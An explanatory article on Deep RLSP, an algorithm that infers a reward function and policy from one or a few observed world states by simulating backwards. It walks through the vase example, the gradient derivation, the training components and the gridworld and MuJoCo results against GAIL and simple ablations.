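# Deep RLSP: inferring what to do from a single observed state by simulating the past

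## What can one state of the world reveal about what someone wants?

Deep RLSP (Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past) is an algorithm that infers what someone was trying to do from one or a few snapshots of the environment they acted in. It simulates backwards from each snapshot to reconstruct what led to it. From these reconstructions it derives a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and a policy, which is a rule for acting. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) introduced the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots.

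Deep RLSP addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to specify the reward, and the program ignores anything the specification leaves out. If a household robot earns reward only for reaching a door, it loses none by smashing a vase on the way. The program can instead learn the reward from human feedback, but that takes a lot of human time. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Lindner and Shah (2021) say that using human feedback to teach a simulated cheetah to run forward takes 750 comparisons between video clips.

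### The vase and the carpets

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the condition of a room is evidence about what the people living there want. This evidence takes no extra effort to collect, because people have usually been arranging the room to suit themselves for a while before a robot arrives.

The main example in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) is a room with a breakable vase in the middle. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She asks a robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she did not care either way, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The remaining explanation is that she took care to avoid it. The robot can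 conclude nothing about the room's carpets, because the room would look the same whether Alice likes walking on them or hates it.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes straight through the vase. If she is indifferent to vases, she picks a route at random, and the vase has a one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. If she cares about the vase, it almost always survives. An intact vase after ten crossings therefore favours "she cares" over "she is indifferent" by about a thousand to one. The ratio is one to one for the carpets, as it would be for a vase in a corner that Alice never had reason to visit.

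Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a goal that people can reach either by a paved path or by crossing a carpet. Because walking on the carpet leaves traces, people must have been avoiding it if it is pristine, and a robot can reasonably do the same.

A single state can also point to a task. Apples don't end up in a basket by themselves, so a full basket beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked. But Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, concludes that the idea works best for things that should stay as they are. This is useful because these are the preferences people are most likely to forget to mention.

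### Why the past comes into it

Much of what a robot finds in a room has nothing to do with anyone's wishes, so the simpler rule of keeping everything as it is can fail, even though it would also save the vase. A vase that has stood on a table for a year gathers dust whatever Alice wants, so the dust is no sign that she likes dusty vases. In one of the 2019 tests, a toy train runs around a track, and a robot that penalises every departure from the observed state steps on the train, because a broken train stays where it is.

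Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the difference in terms of effort. An outcome that takes effort from Alice, such as a vase surviving years of foot traffic, would occur under only a few of the reward functions she might have, so seeing it rules out most of them. Seeing an outcome that takes no effort rules out almost nothing, because it would occur under nearly all of them. To tell the two apart, the robot has to know what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else, which it can only learn by simulating her past under different assumptions about her reward.

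People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 pictures of small grid-shaped rooms. Each room had up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs dropped by an unseen person. Participants judged which goal the person was heading for and, if there was more than one door, which door they had used. A computer model that reconstructed the possible paths and added up their probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgments. The experimenters had told participants that the person would go directly to one of the three goals, which made the task much easier than it would be in a real room. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review this research and describe a finding that parallels the dusty vase. People tend to take order as a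 sign that someone created it, but this tendency can disappear or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

### The vocabulary

RLSP, the 2019 algorithm that Deep RLSP extends, turns this reasoning into a calculation. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a horizon T, the number of time steps. The process also has dynamics, which give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

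A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. In RLSP, the robot arrives at time 0, so Alice's trajectory runs from an unrecorded start state s_-T to the observed state s_0.

The reward is linear in features of the state. A feature function φ turns each state s into a short list of numbers, such as how many vases are broken and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and the reward is the weighted sum θ · φ(s). A weight of −1 on broken vases means that each one lowers the reward by 1. Learning what Alice wants means finding the weights θ.

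Nobody acts perfectly, so RLSP treats Alice as Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, but not always the best one. In symbols,

π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp Q(s, a; θ),

where Q measures how much reward she can expect in total if she takes action a now and goes on acting in the same imperfect way. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth five units more is about 150 times as likely. When nothing is at stake she behaves almost at random. The vase argument relies on this randomness. An indifferent Alice who happened to have a fixed habit of walking on the left could leave the vase standing for ever, and the robot would wrongly credit her with caring about it. Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the model: if all one assumes about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin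 of the best, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. The input is normally a set of demonstrations, which are whole trajectories. The version RLSP builds on uses gradient ascent to search for the reward weights θ that make the demonstrations most probable. Apart from a correction for chance in the dynamics, each step compares the features along the demonstration with those a person with the current θ would be expected to collect from the same starting point. A feature's weight goes up if the demonstration has more of it than expected and down if it has less.

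### From one state to a reward

Alice has left no demonstration, only the last state of one. Shah and colleagues therefore look for the θ that makes this last state most probable. Since any past that ends in s_0 might be the true one, they add up the probabilities of all of them:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every trajectory τ that ends in s_0.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its start state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that Alice takes the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state.

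Gradient ascent needs the slope of ln p(s_0 | θ), which is the slope of p(s_0 | θ) divided by p(s_0 | θ) itself. The slope of the sum is the sum of the slopes, and each trajectory contributes p(τ | θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ). Dividing p(τ | θ) by p(s_0 | θ) gives the probability of that past once the robot has seen s_0. So

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | s_0, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ).

The last factor is the ordinary gradient of inverse reinforcement learning. RLSP in effect treats every possible past as a demonstration, computes how each one would change θ, and averages the changes, weighted by the probability of each past.

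In the vase room, a past in which Alice breaks the vase has zero probability, because it cannot end with the vase intact. If the current θ is indifferent to vases, an Alice with that θ would sometimes break one from the same starting points. The remaining pasts contain no broken vases, so the difference is negative and the reward weight on broken vases falls. Changing θ also changes which pasts are probable, so the algorithm must recompute the average after every step. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole range of plausible θ, but found it slower and noisier and did not pursue it.

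Listing the pasts one by one is hopeless even in a small room. With five actions and twenty steps Alice has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. Dynamic programming avoids the list by using the Markov property: once the computer has the probability that Alice is in a given state at a given step, it no longer matters how she got there. One sweep backwards through time yields her policy. A sweep forwards then updates a single running total for each state,

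p(s_t+1) = Σ p(s_t) π(a_t | s_t) P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t), over all states s_t and actions a_t,

and a second running total of the same kind accumulates the gradient. In a gridworld, a toy environment of a few squares and objects, this is quick and exact.

The method needs a table with a row for every state, though, and no such table exists for a robot with moving joints, because its joint angles and velocities vary continuously. Even dividing twelve such numbers into ten coarse bins each would produce a trillion rows. Running many simulated Alices forwards and keeping the ones that finish in s_0 doesn't help either, because the chance of hitting one exact state in a continuous space is practically nil.

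### What RLSP needs to know in advance

RLSP can infer so much from one state only because it is also given the dynamics, the features, the horizon and a start state (or at least a probability for each possible one). Shah and colleagues call known dynamics and hand-written features unrealistic assumptions, but necessary ones when learning from only a single state. The dynamics let RLSP treat the dust differently from the intact vase. The features limit the rewards that the algorithm can consider. Without that limit, a reward of one for the exact state s_0 and zero for every other state would explain the observation very well but be useless.

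The start state also affects what can be inferred. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing Alice walk out of San Francisco airport, where the flight she probably took depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. In the vase room, giving RLSP Alice's exact start state had a drawback. Only a few pasts fitted, and most of them happened to cross carpets, so the algorithm gave carpets a small, unwarranted positive weight. When it treated every start state as equally likely, that weight fell to nearly zero, which is correct by the argument about carpets. The penalty on broken vases also shrank, because in many of the additional pasts Alice never came near the vase.

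The horizon is how long Alice has been acting, and Shah and colleagues tested what happens when RLSP assumes the wrong one. They varied the assumed horizon, with all start states equally likely, and had a robot act on the inferred reward combined with its own incomplete instructions. They then measured what share of the achievable true reward the robot collected. Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. Someone who has taken only one or two steps could be heading toward almost any goal, so the reward stays uncertain.

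When the assumed horizon was too long, RLSP still inferred what the robot should not do, but it got worse at inferring tasks. The evidence against breaking a vase even grew stronger, because a vase is less likely to survive a hundred steps by chance than ten. But two apples in a basket, which suggest that Alice is a keen picker if she has had only a short while, suggest that she hardly cares about apples if she has had a hundred steps. In a room where Alice had put a battery into a toy train, the only explanation under a hundred-step horizon was that she had waited until the 98th step to do it, which hardly fits any reward. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have done on its instructions alone. Shah and colleagues warn that the effects may be this mild only in gridworlds. Real people make long plans, and a robot that sees only the end of one might infer a bad reward.

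In a gridworld, the programmer can write down all four inputs. A larger environment has too many states to list and no obvious features, and a robot cannot learn how the world works from one snapshot. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a robot might learn a model of the dynamics while acting and use it to simulate the past. They left open how to train such a model and how to obtain the features, the start state and the horizon.

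## How does Deep RLSP simulate the past and learn a reward from it?

Deep RLSP uses the same gradient as RLSP, a weighted average over all possible pasts, but estimates it from a sample of likely pasts instead of computing it exactly. More probable pasts appear in the sample more often, so a plain average of the sample approximates the weighted average. Each sampled past must end in exactly s_0, which forward simulations would almost never do, so Deep RLSP starts at s_0 and simulates backwards.

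### Drawing a past that ends in the right place

To reconstruct the last step before s_0, the robot can first guess Alice's last action, a_-1, and then the state s_-1 in which she took it. For the step before that, it might seem to need everything it has guessed so far. The Markov property makes this unnecessary: given s_-1, what happened afterwards adds no information about what happened before. The probability of a whole past therefore splits into small steps of the same kind:

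p(s_-T, a_-T, …, s_-1, a_-1 | s_0, θ) = Π p(a_t | s_t+1, θ) p(s_t | s_t+1, a_t, θ), for t from −1 back to −T.

The factor p(a_t | s_t+1, θ) is the inverse policy, π⁻¹, which predicts the last action from the resulting state. The factor p(s_t | s_t+1, a_t, θ) is the inverse environment dynamics, P⁻¹, which predicts the previous state from the current state and the action. If Alice is standing just inside the north door, π⁻¹ might assign most of its probability to a step north, and P⁻¹ would then place her one square further south. Alternating between the two produces a trajectory of any length that ends in s_0.

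Bayes' rule shows what the inverse policy depends on:

π⁻¹(a | s′) ∝ Σ p(s) π(a | s, θ) P(s′ | s, a), over all previous states s,

where p(s) is the probability that Alice was in state s one step earlier. Her policy π is part of the formula, so the inverse policy changes whenever θ does. Someone who likes carpets and someone who hates them may arrive at the same square by different moves.

The inverse dynamics also depend on her policy, unless the current state and the last action leave only one possible previous state. For example, a pendulum's angle and speed, together with the last push it received, determine where it was a moment ago. A heap of shards is much weaker evidence of where the vase stood. Lindner and colleagues train their inverse dynamics model on the movements of a robot acting at random, so the model is correct for every θ only when there is one possible previous state,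 as with the pendulum.

### Backward minus forward

Deep RLSP applies the usual gradient of inverse reinforcement learning, with simulated pasts in place of demonstrations. The estimator that Lindner and colleagues arrive at is

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) ≈ E_back[φ(s_-T) + … + φ(s_0)] − E_fwd[φ(s′_-T) + … + φ(s′_0)].

E_back is the average over trajectories simulated backwards from s_0. E_fwd is the average over trajectories that start where the backward ones end (s′_-T = s_-T) and follow the current policy forwards for T steps.

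The two averages differ because the backward simulations all start from s_0, while the forward ones can end anywhere. The difference reflects how far s_0 is from what the current policy would have produced. If the backward simulations started from the states where the current policy typically ends up, the averages would cancel, because the backward models are meant to be the inverses of the forward ones.

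Here is a constructed example. Let the features be (1, 0) while the vase is intact and (0, 1) once it is broken, let T be 2, and suppose the current θ favours breaking the vase. A broken vase cannot become whole again. In every past that ends with an intact vase, the vase was therefore intact in all three states, and the backward counts are (3, 0). The forward simulations start from the same intact vase, but under the current policy Alice smashes it on her first move, so the forward counts are (1, 2). The gradient is

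(3, 0) − (1, 2) = (+2, −2),

which raises the weight on intact vases and lowers the weight on broken ones.

The gradient gets smaller as θ improves. If Alice breaks the vase with probability one half at each step, the forward counts average (1.75, 1.25) and the gradient falls to (+1.25, −1.25). If the probability is one in ten, the gradient is only (+0.29, −0.29). Dust never affects θ, because it settles on the vase in the forward simulations just as it does in the backward ones and cancels out.

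Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it makes sense to match feature counts. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. A policy that matches the demonstrator's counts therefore earns as much expected reward as the demonstrator even if the inferred θ is wrong, and many different values of θ can produce the same match. For Deep RLSP, this guarantee depends on how accurate the simulated pasts are, because the method reconstructs the demonstrator's behavior instead of observing it.

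### The term that Deep RLSP leaves out

The exact gradient for a trajectory, which Shah and colleagues derived for RLSP, has one more part:

Σ ( E[F(s′_t+1)] − F(s_t+1) ), over the steps t from −T to −1.

F(s) is the total features Alice can expect to collect from state s onwards under the current θ. The expectation E averages over all the states her action could have led to. Each step thus compares what she could expect when she acted with what she actually got. Shah and colleagues explain that she did not know which state would follow, so the correction removes the extra credit the observed state would otherwise receive. They derived the exact gradient because they found the usual approximation, which omits this correction, insufficient for learning from a single state.

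Lindner and colleagues drop the term, arguing that it is zero in expectation. That is true of trajectories generated forwards, because the states that follow an action average out to the expected ones. Gleave and Toyer make the same simplification when they derive the standard gradient, but warn that it is not exact for a finite set of demonstrations, although it is a reasonable approximation for a large one. Deep RLSP has a further problem because its simulated pasts must all end in s_0, which favours chance outcomes that lead there.

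A small calculation, which is not from Lindner and colleagues' paper, shows that the term need not vanish. Suppose that a draught leaves a door open or shut, each with probability one half, whatever Alice does. T is 1, and the robot finds the door open. Since p(open | θ) is one half for every θ, the true gradient is zero, and the open door is no evidence about her wishes. The backward count is φ(s_-1) + φ(open), and the forward count is φ(s_-1) + ½φ(open) + ½φ(shut). The estimator therefore gives

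½ (φ(open) − φ(shut)),

and the robot starts to believe that Alice likes open doors. The missing term is ½φ(open) + ½φ(shut) − φ(open), which is exactly the negative of this amount and would bring the total back to zero.

This error persists throughout learning. In the vase room, the gradient shrinks because the policy changes, but here no policy affects how often the draught shuts the door, so every update pushes θ in the same direction by the same amount.

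If the robot had a snapshot from after each of many draughts, the door would be open in about half the snapshots, and the errors would nearly cancel. In general, the missing term averages to zero when the observed states occur as often as the current θ predicts, because the reconstructed pasts then together form an unselected sample. "Zero in expectation" is therefore a fair description for many snapshots and the right θ, but Deep RLSP is designed to work from one or a few.

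The same problem occurs in other parts of reinforcement learning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes finding good actions by assuming that the agent succeeds and inferring its actions from that assumption. When chance affects the outcome, this makes risky actions look too good, because one very favourable result can outweigh several likely bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that assuming success shifts the inferred transition probabilities away from the true ones and towards favourable outcomes.

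Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling game to show how badly this can go. One action always pays 1, while the other two are gambles that lose on average. A policy that copies the recorded games with a payoff of 1 gambles a third of the time, because a third of those games were lucky gambles. It loses 0.17 per game on average, and more data does not fix this.

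In a deterministic environment, an action can lead to only one state, so Alice gets the state she expects and the missing term is exactly zero. Lindner and colleagues describe MuJoCo, the physics simulator in which they test Deep RLSP, as "almost deterministic". Paster and colleagues also class its walking and running tasks as deterministic or nearly so, and they argue that this kind of error doesn't show up on such benchmarks. Leaving out the term therefore probably had little effect on the published experiments, but it could matter much more in a draughty house, where outcomes are less predictable.

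### Training the parts

The estimator needs a feature function, a policy, an inverse policy, inverse dynamics and a way to simulate the environment forwards in time. Training begins with a dataset of a robot acting at random, which requires no human input.

A neural network that mapped states directly to rewards could reward s_0 and nothing else, a useless explanation that RLSP's hand-written features ruled out. Deep RLSP therefore keeps the reward a weighted sum of features and learns the features beforehand with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, with some random noise, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the state from them. The encoder's numbers serve as the features φ(s).

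The autoencoder is trained on random behaviour, without information about which state the robot will later observe, so training does not push it towards a feature that singles out s_0. Its training also includes no information about what people care about. If no weighted sum of its features separates intact vases from broken ones, no choice of θ can protect the vase. Lindner and colleagues note that any other self-supervised method (one that learns from unlabelled data) could replace the autoencoder.

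**Policy.** For each θ, the algorithm must work out how a Boltzmann-rational user with that reward would behave. RLSP did this by sweeping through a table. Deep RLSP uses soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus makes it suitable because, as Levine shows, maximising the two together leads to a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q, as RLSP assumes Alice does. He also notes that the size of the rewards sets the balance between reward and randomness. In this model, doubling every weight in θ describes a user with the same tastes who makes fewer mistakes.

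The **inverse policy** learns to predict an action from the state that follows it, using supervised learning on transitions that the current policy produces. Several actions may be plausible. If Alice could have stepped left or right to reach her present position, a network that predicts one average action would predict that she stood still. Lindner and colleagues therefore use a mixture density network, which outputs a combination of several bell curves and so can give both left and right a high probability and standing still a low one.

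The **inverse dynamics model** is an ordinary feed-forward network trained on the random dataset. It predicts a single previous state, since there is usually less left to guess once the action is known. Its inputs and outputs are raw observations, such as joint positions and velocities, so each backward trajectory ends in a state description that the simulator can start from. The algorithm uses the autoencoder's features only when it adds up the counts.

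Deep RLSP does not learn the forward dynamics, because it has the simulator.

### The algorithm from start to finish

Before the main loop, the algorithm trains the autoencoder and the inverse dynamics and sets T to 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the current reward, θ · φ(s).
2. The inverse policy catches up with the new policy. A replay buffer stores states from earlier in the run, but the actions that went with them came from older policies. The current policy therefore picks a new action in each stored state, the simulator computes what follows, and the inverse policy trains on the results.
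3. The inverse policy and inverse dynamics simulate T steps backwards from s_0. The policy and the simulator then run T steps forwards from wherever the backward simulations ended.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average forward counts from the average backward counts and moves θ a small step in that direction.

Lindner and colleagues average over 200 simulated trajectories to estimate each gradient. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the error in each estimate is about a fourteenth of the spread among single trajectories. If the robot has several observed states, it computes a gradient for each and averages them, assuming that the same reward explains them all.

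Deep RLSP increases T by one each time the gradient becomes small, until T reaches 10. This gradual lengthening is called a curriculum. At the start, θ and the inverse policy that depends on it are little more than guesses. Simulating ten steps into the past could therefore end in almost any state, whereas one step stays close to s_0.

Simulating even one step gives a useful update to θ. With T = 1, the shared starting state cancels, and the estimator reduces to φ(s_0) minus the average features of the states that the current policy would reach instead. The reward therefore starts as a preference for s_0 over nearby alternatives. Longer horizons add the states that a user would have had to pass through on the way to s_0. By the time training reaches these horizons, the policy and its inverse describe a more plausible user.

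### What still has to come from outside

RLSP needed the features, start state, horizon and dynamics in advance. Deep RLSP learns the features. It doesn't need a known start state, because it simulates backward for T steps and treats whatever state it reaches as the start, even if that is an unlikely place to start. The horizon is still an input, since someone has to decide where the curriculum stops.

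Deep RLSP learns to run the environment's dynamics backwards and no longer needs a table of transition probabilities, but it still needs a simulator that computes what happens next. This simulator must also be able to start from any state the backward models propose. That is easy in MuJoCo, where a program can set a robot's joints to any position and speed. A household robot cannot reset the living room to how it may have looked ten minutes ago and watch what happens, so it would need an accurate forward model as well.

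## How well does it recover the intended behaviour?

The Deep RLSP experiments had no human participants. In the gridworlds, Alice is a simulated person whose preferences the programmers wrote down. In the robot tests, Lindner and colleagues replaced her with a policy they had already trained. They gave Deep RLSP one or a few states sampled from that policy's behaviour and checked whether the robot learned to behave the same way.

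When the researchers know the reward behind the snapshots, they can score the result exactly, but the problem is also easier than the one in Alice's living room. Deep RLSP assumes that its user pursues only a fixed reward, which fits a policy trained on one better than it fits people, who have habits and change their minds. The "human" and the "robot" also had the same body, so the policy inferred for the user could control the robot directly, whereas a household robot that inferred how Alice moves her legs would still have to work out how to use its wheels.

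The robot tests use three simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The inverted pendulum is a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motors, and the hopper is a single leg with three motors.

### The comparison methods

The baseline from earlier work is GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*), which copies a demonstrator without first inferring a reward. It alternates between training two neural networks, a discriminator and an imitator. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and the imitator learns, by reinforcement learning, to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. If the discriminator can no longer tell them apart, the imitator is visiting the same states and taking the same actions about as often as the demonstrator.

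A snapshot contains no action, so Lindner and colleagues gave GAIL the action and the next state along with each observed state. GAIL therefore had more information per snapshot than Deep RLSP, but much less data overall than it usually gets. The tests used 1, 10 or 50 states. The smallest dataset Ho and Ermon used for the cheetah and the hopper had four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, or roughly 200 pairs. Trained on those pairs, GAIL's cheetah earned an average return (total reward over an episode) of 4,516, compared with 4,463 for the demonstrator and −282 for a random policy.

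The other two methods are ablations, which means that they leave out part of Deep RLSP to show how much that part contributes. AverageFeatures leaves out the past. It averages the features of the observed states, scales the result to length one, and uses it as the reward weights:

θ ∝ average of φ(s_0) over the observed states.

The robot then earns reward for resembling the snapshots. Unlike Deep RLSP, AverageFeatures never subtracts the features that the current policy would produce.

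Waypoints compares the robot's state with each snapshot separately and counts only the best match:

r(s) = the largest value of φ(s_0) · φ(s) over the observed states, with each φ(s_0) scaled to length one.

With several snapshots, the robot can earn reward by moving from one to another, whereas AverageFeatures would push it toward their average. With one snapshot, the two methods are identical.

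### The gridworlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds, each testing a different kind of inference. The table compares their results for exact RLSP, given Alice's starting state, with those for a simpler rule that penalises any departure from the observed features.

| Gridworld | What the robot should do | Exact RLSP | Penalising change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Reach a door without breaking the vase | Succeeds | Succeeds |
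| Toy train | Leave the moving train unbroken, wherever it is on the track | Succeeds | Fails |
| Apples | Go on picking apples, with no instructions at all | Succeeds | Fails |
| Batteries | Use up a battery to keep the train running, even if the instructions mention only the door | Succeeds | Fails |
| Far-away vase | Spare a vase that Alice never had reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds |

Lindner and colleagues gave Deep RLSP hand-written features in these environments, and it matched exact RLSP on all five. This is good evidence that a sample of simulated pasts can stand in for the full sum over every past. It does not test the autoencoder, because the hand-written features replaced it. Matching exact RLSP also does not mean getting everything right, since exact RLSP breaks the far-away vase.

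AverageFeatures failed on several of the gridworlds, partly because of how the features encode the world. In the room gridworld, one feature counts broken vases. That count is zero in the snapshot, so AverageFeatures gives it a weight of zero and the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. If the feature counted intact vases instead, its value would be one, its weight would be positive, and AverageFeatures would protect the vase. The choice of feature matters much less for Deep RLSP, because subtracting the forward counts from the backward ones penalises breakage either way.

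Counting features differently would not fix AverageFeatures in every environment. The toy train has a feature for each position on the track, and the observed state shows it in only one. AverageFeatures rewards the train for being there, although its position only reflects when the state was observed. In Deep RLSP, the train's position largely cancels out.

### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

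For the robot tests with a known reward, Lindner and colleagues first trained a reference policy on that reward and took the snapshots from it. They ran each method with three random seeds and reported the average return with its standard error. Deep RLSP learned to move the cheetah and the hopper forward, though not as well as policies trained directly on the true reward.

AverageFeatures often did better than Deep RLSP. On the backward-running cheetah task with ten snapshots, the reference policy scored 13,361, AverageFeatures scored 12,829 (96% of the reference), and Deep RLSP scored 7,917 (59%). Simulating the past apparently hurt performance on this task. Errors in Deep RLSP's inverse policy and inverse dynamics, which AverageFeatures doesn't use, may explain much of the gap.

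Running is unusually easy to infer from a single state. As Lindner and colleagues point out, a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as joint positions, so it already shows which way the robot is going. Suppose, to simplify, that one of the features is backward speed and that its value in the observed state is 8. AverageFeatures gives that feature a positive weight, so the robot gets more reward the faster it runs backward. The true reward also increases with speed, so this crude method gets nearly the right answer. A photograph of a cheetah in mid-stride would be a harder test, because the legs might look much the same in either direction and the method would have to reconstruct the movement.

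Deep RLSP did worse on the pendulum. One of its scores was 335 with a standard error of 333, which most likely means that it solved the task in one run and failed almost completely in the other two. Keeping the pole up for a whole episode earns 1,000, and runs scoring 1,000, 2 and 3 would give an average of 335 and a standard error of about 333.

Even the success on the pendulum was helped by the data used to train Deep RLSP's models, which included behaviour from the expert policy as well as random actions. A pole under random control soon falls over, so random data would contain few of the states that matter. But the expert data gave the method evidence of skilled behaviour beyond the snapshots, which are supposed to be its only source.

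GAIL solved the pendulum but failed on the cheetah. In Ho and Ermon's tests, it imitated a running cheetah well from about 200 state-action pairs, so this failure is weak evidence about how GAIL performs in ordinary use. But it shows that a method built for demonstrations can fail when it receives almost none of the demonstration.

### Why the hopper results reverse

Deep RLSP did worse than GAIL on the standard hopper task, in which an episode ends when the hopper falls. It did better than GAIL on a version Lindner and colleagues also tried, in which the episode continues after a fall and the hopper receives a penalty instead.

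Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe a bias in GAIL that helps to explain the reversal. A common choice for the imitator's reward is

r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a)),

where D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that the pair came from the demonstrator. This reward can never be negative. Suppose the imitator hops so well that D is 0.5, but falls after 20 steps. It collects 0.69 per step, or about 14 in total. If it instead stands still for 1,000 steps and D is only 0.2, it collects 0.22 per step, or about 223. Staying up pays even when the imitation is poor.

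The hopper's true reward also includes a bonus for every step it stays up, so a policy that merely stands still can score respectably. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a reward of this form makes it hard to credit good performance to what GAIL has learned from the demonstrator, because a robot can often solve such a task as long as the reward is positive. When a fall no longer ends the episode, every episode has the same length and this advantage disappears.

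Deep RLSP has no such built-in bonus and is unlikely to learn one, because of how its gradient works. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in every state. Its total is the same in backward and forward simulations of equal length, so the difference is zero and the feature's weight never changes. This is harmless if all episodes are equally long, since adding a constant to the reward then doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if a fall ends the episode, the constant affects whether staying up longer increases the total reward. A hopper whose learned reward is negative in most states does best by falling over at once. A method could therefore look much worse under one termination rule than under the other, even if it had learned just as much about hopping. This is only a possible explanation of what went wrong in the published runs, since it comes from reasoning about the gradient and not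 from measurements.

### Skills that nobody wrote a reward for

Deep RLSP is meant for situations in which nobody can write down the reward, so running is not a very informative test. For a better one, Lindner and colleagues turned to DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills), an algorithm that finds behaviours without being told what to look for. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, train one policy to perform many skills, each labelled by a code z. A second network, q, learns to predict the next state from the current state and the code. The robot's reward is

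r = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, z′) over randomly chosen codes z′ ].

If the robot's next state is eight times as probable under its own code as under an average one, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the state is equally probable under every code, the reward is zero. The policy therefore learns predictable skills that differ from one another.

Lindner and colleagues chose two of the cheetah skills that DADS produced, balancing on the front leg and jumping. These are a harder test than running in one respect. The "user" in these experiments was pursuing a reward that depends on how one state follows another, while Deep RLSP can only infer a reward that depends on one state at a time.

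Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state. Lindner and colleagues say that the cheetah learned the basics of the skill, but that its head sometimes touched the ground and it did not seem especially good at balancing. The short horizon may partly explain this weakness. These results come from the policy trained alongside the reward. Training a new policy on the finished reward gave worse results.

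Jumping took about 50 states, probably more than balancing because a single state shows less of the skill. A balancing cheetah stays close to one posture, so almost any moment represents the whole skill. A jumping cheetah crouches, pushes off, flies and lands, and a single state from mid-flight doesn't show much of that sequence. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that DADS skills are identifiable by the transitions they produce, not just by the current state.

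Averaging the snapshots is a poor way to recover a cycle like this. If the cheetah is rising at 3 metres per second in one snapshot and falling at 3 metres per second in another, its average vertical speed is zero, the same as if it were standing still. Waypoints keeps the two snapshots separate, but its reward doesn't require the robot to visit both, so the robot can settle near whichever one scores best. Deep RLSP should have an advantage here because its simulated pasts include the states that lead up to each snapshot.

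Lindner and colleagues found that the full method reproduced the skills better than its ablations, but they judged this by watching videos, because balancing and jumping had no true reward and so no obvious score to report. They also tried a more objective measure of how closely the learned policies resembled the originals, using a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell two sources of behaviour apart. The results were inconclusive. Such a classifier may detect a slight difference in how the cheetah holds its back leg, and so distinguish a good imitation from the original as easily as a bad one.

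A simpler measurement, such as how long the cheetah keeps its head and back leg off the ground, might have been more useful. It would not capture the whole skill, but it would quantify the one comparison in which simulating the past seems to help a robot with moving joints. On the running tasks, where the researchers did have a numerical measure, AverageFeatures often did better than Deep RLSP.

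## What keeps the method from wider use?

Deep RLSP needs good models of how the environment and its user behave in reverse. Lindner and colleagues say these inverse models were hard to train and could be a significant barrier to using the method in practice.

### Errors that build up over the simulated past

The published experiments simulate at most 10 steps into the past. Lindner and colleagues also tried up to 30 steps, and the results got worse. In the reconstructed trajectories, the first 10 steps seemed reasonable, but the later ones contained much larger errors. They think these errors compound because each backward step starts from an estimated state and adds its own error to the error in that estimate. If every step enlarged the existing error by 20%, it would grow about sixfold in 10 steps and more than 200-fold in 30.

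The ten steps that Deep RLSP simulates in the standard cheetah environment cover only half a second. Lindner and colleagues suspect that this short horizon is why their balancing cheetah sometimes falls over, since behaviour can be unstable over periods longer than the simulated past. To explain why a vase is still intact, the method could need to simulate hours of people walking past it.

Physics can make the past harder to simulate than the future. Friction brings a swinging pendulum to rest however hard someone pushed it, so small errors tend to shrink in a forward simulation. Simulating backwards magnifies them, because two pendulums that now hang almost still may have had very different pasts.

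More recent models have had some success at predicting backwards in time. *LeHami* (2026) describes one that starts from a single image of a pendulum and recovers earlier angles as accurately as later ones. Its estimates of past velocity are more accurate than those of both comparison methods up to 20 steps back when the pendulum swings freely, but only up to 10 when a motor drives it. The model also receives the motor's past forces, whereas Deep RLSP has to infer the user's actions.

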